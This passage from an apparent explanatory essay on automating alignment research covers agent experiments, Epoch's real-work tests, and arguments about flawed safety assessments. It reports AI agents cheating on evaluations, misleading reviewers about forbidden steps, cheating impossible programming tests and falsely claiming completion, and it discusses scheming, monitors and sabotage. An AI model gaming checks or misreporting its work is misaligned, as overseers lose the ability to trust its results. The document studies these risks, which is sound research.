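This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two scores are not equally informative. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the score on this audit, whereas Anthropic's normal training must address much more than these ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would persist through extensive further training on other tasks, which a real developer would need to know. The step from teacher to student was also tiny compared with the whole handover chain.

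#### Cheating

Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one of these. One agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a final result.

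The precautions clearly helped, but the 2.4% figure includes only what the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and made the final judgment on suspected cheating, so the checks may miss any kind of cheating that it doesn't recognize. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a model more strongly driven to raise its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

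### Research without a score

The research group Epoch AI tested how well models do on work that hasn't been turned into a number to maximise. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

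In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is worrying for any plan in which AI reviews AI research, because a model that can't recognize better work may also miss flaws in its own safety assessment.

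Epoch used only a few tasks, and none was alignment research. The models are also improving quickly, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests. But the results are consistent with *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. At the moment, agents are much better at improving a score than at deciding which questions are worth researching.

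### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

These experiments differ largely in whether their tasks are crisp or fuzzy, a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues take from Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Examples are proving a theorem and writing code that has to pass a good set of tests. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree.

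Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but people recognise one immediately and can train an AI to do the same. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned this belief only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

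Alignment involves many tasks of this kind because developers can't safely test whether a very powerful AI would do harm if it had a real chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models or signals from inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. Capability researchers have an easier time because they can usually run the model on the task they care about and see how well it does.

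Even a crisp experiment involves fuzzy decisions. In the work on ten failures, calculating the score was crisp, but people had to choose the ten failures, decide whether a benchmark for deception measures deception, and work out what a score of 65% means for a model in everyday use. Deciding which lines of research deserve more money is also fuzzy. The agents made none of these judgements, and a developer would have to hand these judgements to agents too in order to automate all alignment research.

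### How honest agents could get safety wrong

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Before developers deploy the next agent, they need an accurate estimate of the chance that it is scheming.
2. Making that estimate involves fuzzy judgements at which people are systematically bad.
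3. Agents that learn from human judgements will therefore make errors that people do not notice.
4. Ordinary trial and error will not reveal these errors in time.
5. No known training method reliably makes agents good at such judgements.

If these premises are true, developers could do everything in the plan, find no dishonesty, and still deploy a dangerous system because they believe it is safe.

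The first premise is hard to dispute, unless developers can contain the next agent so well that its motives do not matter. The history of science only partly supports the second, because scientists have also got many things right. Physicists usually had plenty of experiments to correct their mistakes, but psychologists have had much more trouble because their hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not be able to tell whether most current work in their field is correct.

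Current models already provide some evidence for the third premise. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. People caught these errors, but the worry is about research in which nobody has a similar way to find them.

The fourth premise is too strong in general, since developers often learn from survivable mistakes. It does hold for what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. That may be only one handover out of many, but developers might not know beforehand which one.

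#### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human alignment research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think that automated research would be worse.

Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. In a made-up example, human researchers make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so 26 errors remain. An AI that makes only 40 errors, all of them subtle, leaves 36. The AI makes fewer errors than the humans, but its published work is less reliable.

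AI may also make unfamiliar kinds of errors. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested what the test is for. A human colleague would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. This mistake is easy to fix once someone has seen it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people would never check.

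There is also more work to review. At an hour each, checking all 1,601 methods in the ten-failures experiment would take one person 40 working weeks. Reviewers under that pressure will probably become less careful. Agents may later invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that relied on it. Some solutions for superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

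The last reason is that AI studies may share more hidden assumptions than human studies do. Agents often have the same weights, training data and habits, just as panels of AI critics share blind spots. This makes their results harder to combine, even when each result is sound.

### Ten tests and one assumption

Suppose a developer thinks its new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. The developer runs ten tests, and the model passes all of them. A safe model always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time.

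If the tests are independent, a schemer would do this with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Since the odds were initially even, the remaining chance of a schemer is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any schemer pass, perhaps because they rely on the same mistaken theory of what drives a model's behaviour. A schemer then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101. The remaining risk is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. The developer who ignored this possibility has underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 90.

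| Evidence | Remaining risk of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten passes, no shared flaw possible | 0.1% |
| Ten passes, 10% chance of a shared flaw | 9% |
| Twenty passes, 10% chance of a shared flaw | 9% |
| Ten passes, 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5% |
| Two unrelated groups of five passes, each with a separate 10% chance of a flaw | 1.6% |

Doubling the number of tests hardly lowers the risk, but basing half the tests on a different assumption lowers it from 9% to 1.6% without any extra tests. Agents that can easily produce hundreds of similar experiments may therefore add less to a safety assessment than one experiment that relies on a different assumption.

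The mistake is also very hard to see by checking each test report separately, because after a single pass the risk is 33% without the possible flaw and 35% with it. Nearly all of the error comes from combining the reports as if they were independent. An estimate of risk should therefore not be much lower than the chance that its main assumption is wrong, however many experiments support it.

The 10% is invented, and estimating the real figure would be a fuzzy judgement. Safety engineers have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these include only the connections somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can study closely. Developers could score the summary by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from it. This would reduce the number of hidden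 connections, though people would have to trust the agents to keep what matters.

### Replies to the argument

Supporters of automation often reply that checking is easier than producing. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since they spent much less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they had a score to start from, and the agents' tricks still surprised them. The argument is strongest for methods and proofs, and weaker for a conclusion like "this model is safe", where finding no mistake is poor evidence that there is none.

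Another proposal is to train agents on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to questions people can't check. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives an example with physics problems at three levels of difficulty. If people can check levels one and two, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two. Good results are some reason to trust it on level three.

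Bowkis and colleagues take the idea seriously but point out that known answers help only if they answer the right question. An AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests perfectly, which would be of little use if those tests do not measure honesty. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research finished after a model's training data ends, or on problems that experts can judge but novices cannot. Researchers could then measure whether a method makes novices better judges. This seems well worth doing, although it would test methods only on questions that humans were able to settle.

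People could also break a hard judgement into easier parts, as in amplification and debate. Experts may still disagree about some of the parts, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the next agent. Existing methods of this kind also lack a good way to combine uncertain conclusions that depend on one another. In the example of the ten tests, a judge could evaluate every test correctly and still arrive at 0.1%. Splitting the work can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment.

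The last reply is that human research is full of errors too. This is a good reason not to demand that automated research be flawless. If competition gives people only a few months, their own assessment may be even worse than an imperfect AI one. But human error is no reason to trust the AI's estimate of 0.1%. A developer that can wait should want better evidence than humans would have produced, because it may also be deploying a more dangerous system than humans would have built.

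*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the more radical argument that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. That may be true, but a safety assessment only has to estimate a risk well enough to inform a decision.

### Carlsmith's account of what could go wrong

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, mainly because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science. He distinguishes work that improves a numerical measure, work that people can test with experiments or mathematics, and "conceptual" work that they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are conceptual, and people have a rather poor record of settling disputes about them. Alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work in their field is any good.

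He plans to automate the experimental work first. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, on how training carries over to new situations, and on reading a model's internal activity. The results would help people evaluate conceptual work, which they could automate later. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as top human alignment researchers does not require major conceptual advances that people can't test.

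He accepts that the safety case for such an AI is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the evidence into one judgement of risk. The disagreement is largely about how much that last step can distort the result. If good experiments leave little to judgement, his order of work is sensible. But if one shared assumption can change the risk estimate from 0.1% to 9%, automating the experiments does not remove the most dangerous part of the work, though it may help people discover the assumption.

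Evaluation is only one of the ways in which he thinks automation could fail.

| Failure | How it would happen | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The AI's research plays to its reviewers' biases | AI help with reviewing, and study of how the AI behaves where people can check it |
| Reward hacking | The AI gets good evaluations by cheating | Stronger checks on the results and on how the AI produced them |
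| Cluelessness | People can't tell what to think of the work | Starting with research that experiments or mathematics can test |
| Too little data | Alignment is a young field with few examples and experts | Creating more data, or finding methods that need less |
| Too little effort | Nobody builds the tools and training that the job requires | Doing this unglamorous work early |
| Too few resources | A good AI researcher exists, but gets too little computing power, money or staff | Committing these to safety work |
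| Too little time | Capabilities advance before the research is done | Slowing the development of capabilities |
| Not enough even in principle | No amount of research at the level of top humans solves alignment | Not building superintelligence, or first finding ways to enhance human researchers |

Carlsmith's list also includes deliberate sabotage by the AI researchers themselves.

The 2026 experiments are more relevant to some of these failures than to others. Reward hacking happened in both studies of AI agents doing research, and checks on unseen data dealt with it fairly well. The agents made progress on known failures despite a lack of data and without needing human ideas, but they had benchmarks for all of those failures. For a new or very rare failure, there may be nothing to measure until someone has seen it happen.

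Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to help with some of the evaluation problems, because a company that wants AI to design drugs or plan a business also needs to know when the AI is wrong. He also warns that companies might solve the general problem of evaluating AI work too late to help alignment, and that a bad safety assessment, unlike a business plan that loses money, may leave no chance to try again.

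Time may be the hardest resource to supply. The agents in the ten-failures experiment could try hundreds of ideas because training for each took about 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues expect more serious failures to appear only when a model works for days, and then only in some runs. If a trial takes three days, running 150 of them one after another takes more than a year, and running them in parallel takes far more computing power. Capability researchers often get results sooner, which adds to the worry that automation will help them more than it helps alignment researchers.
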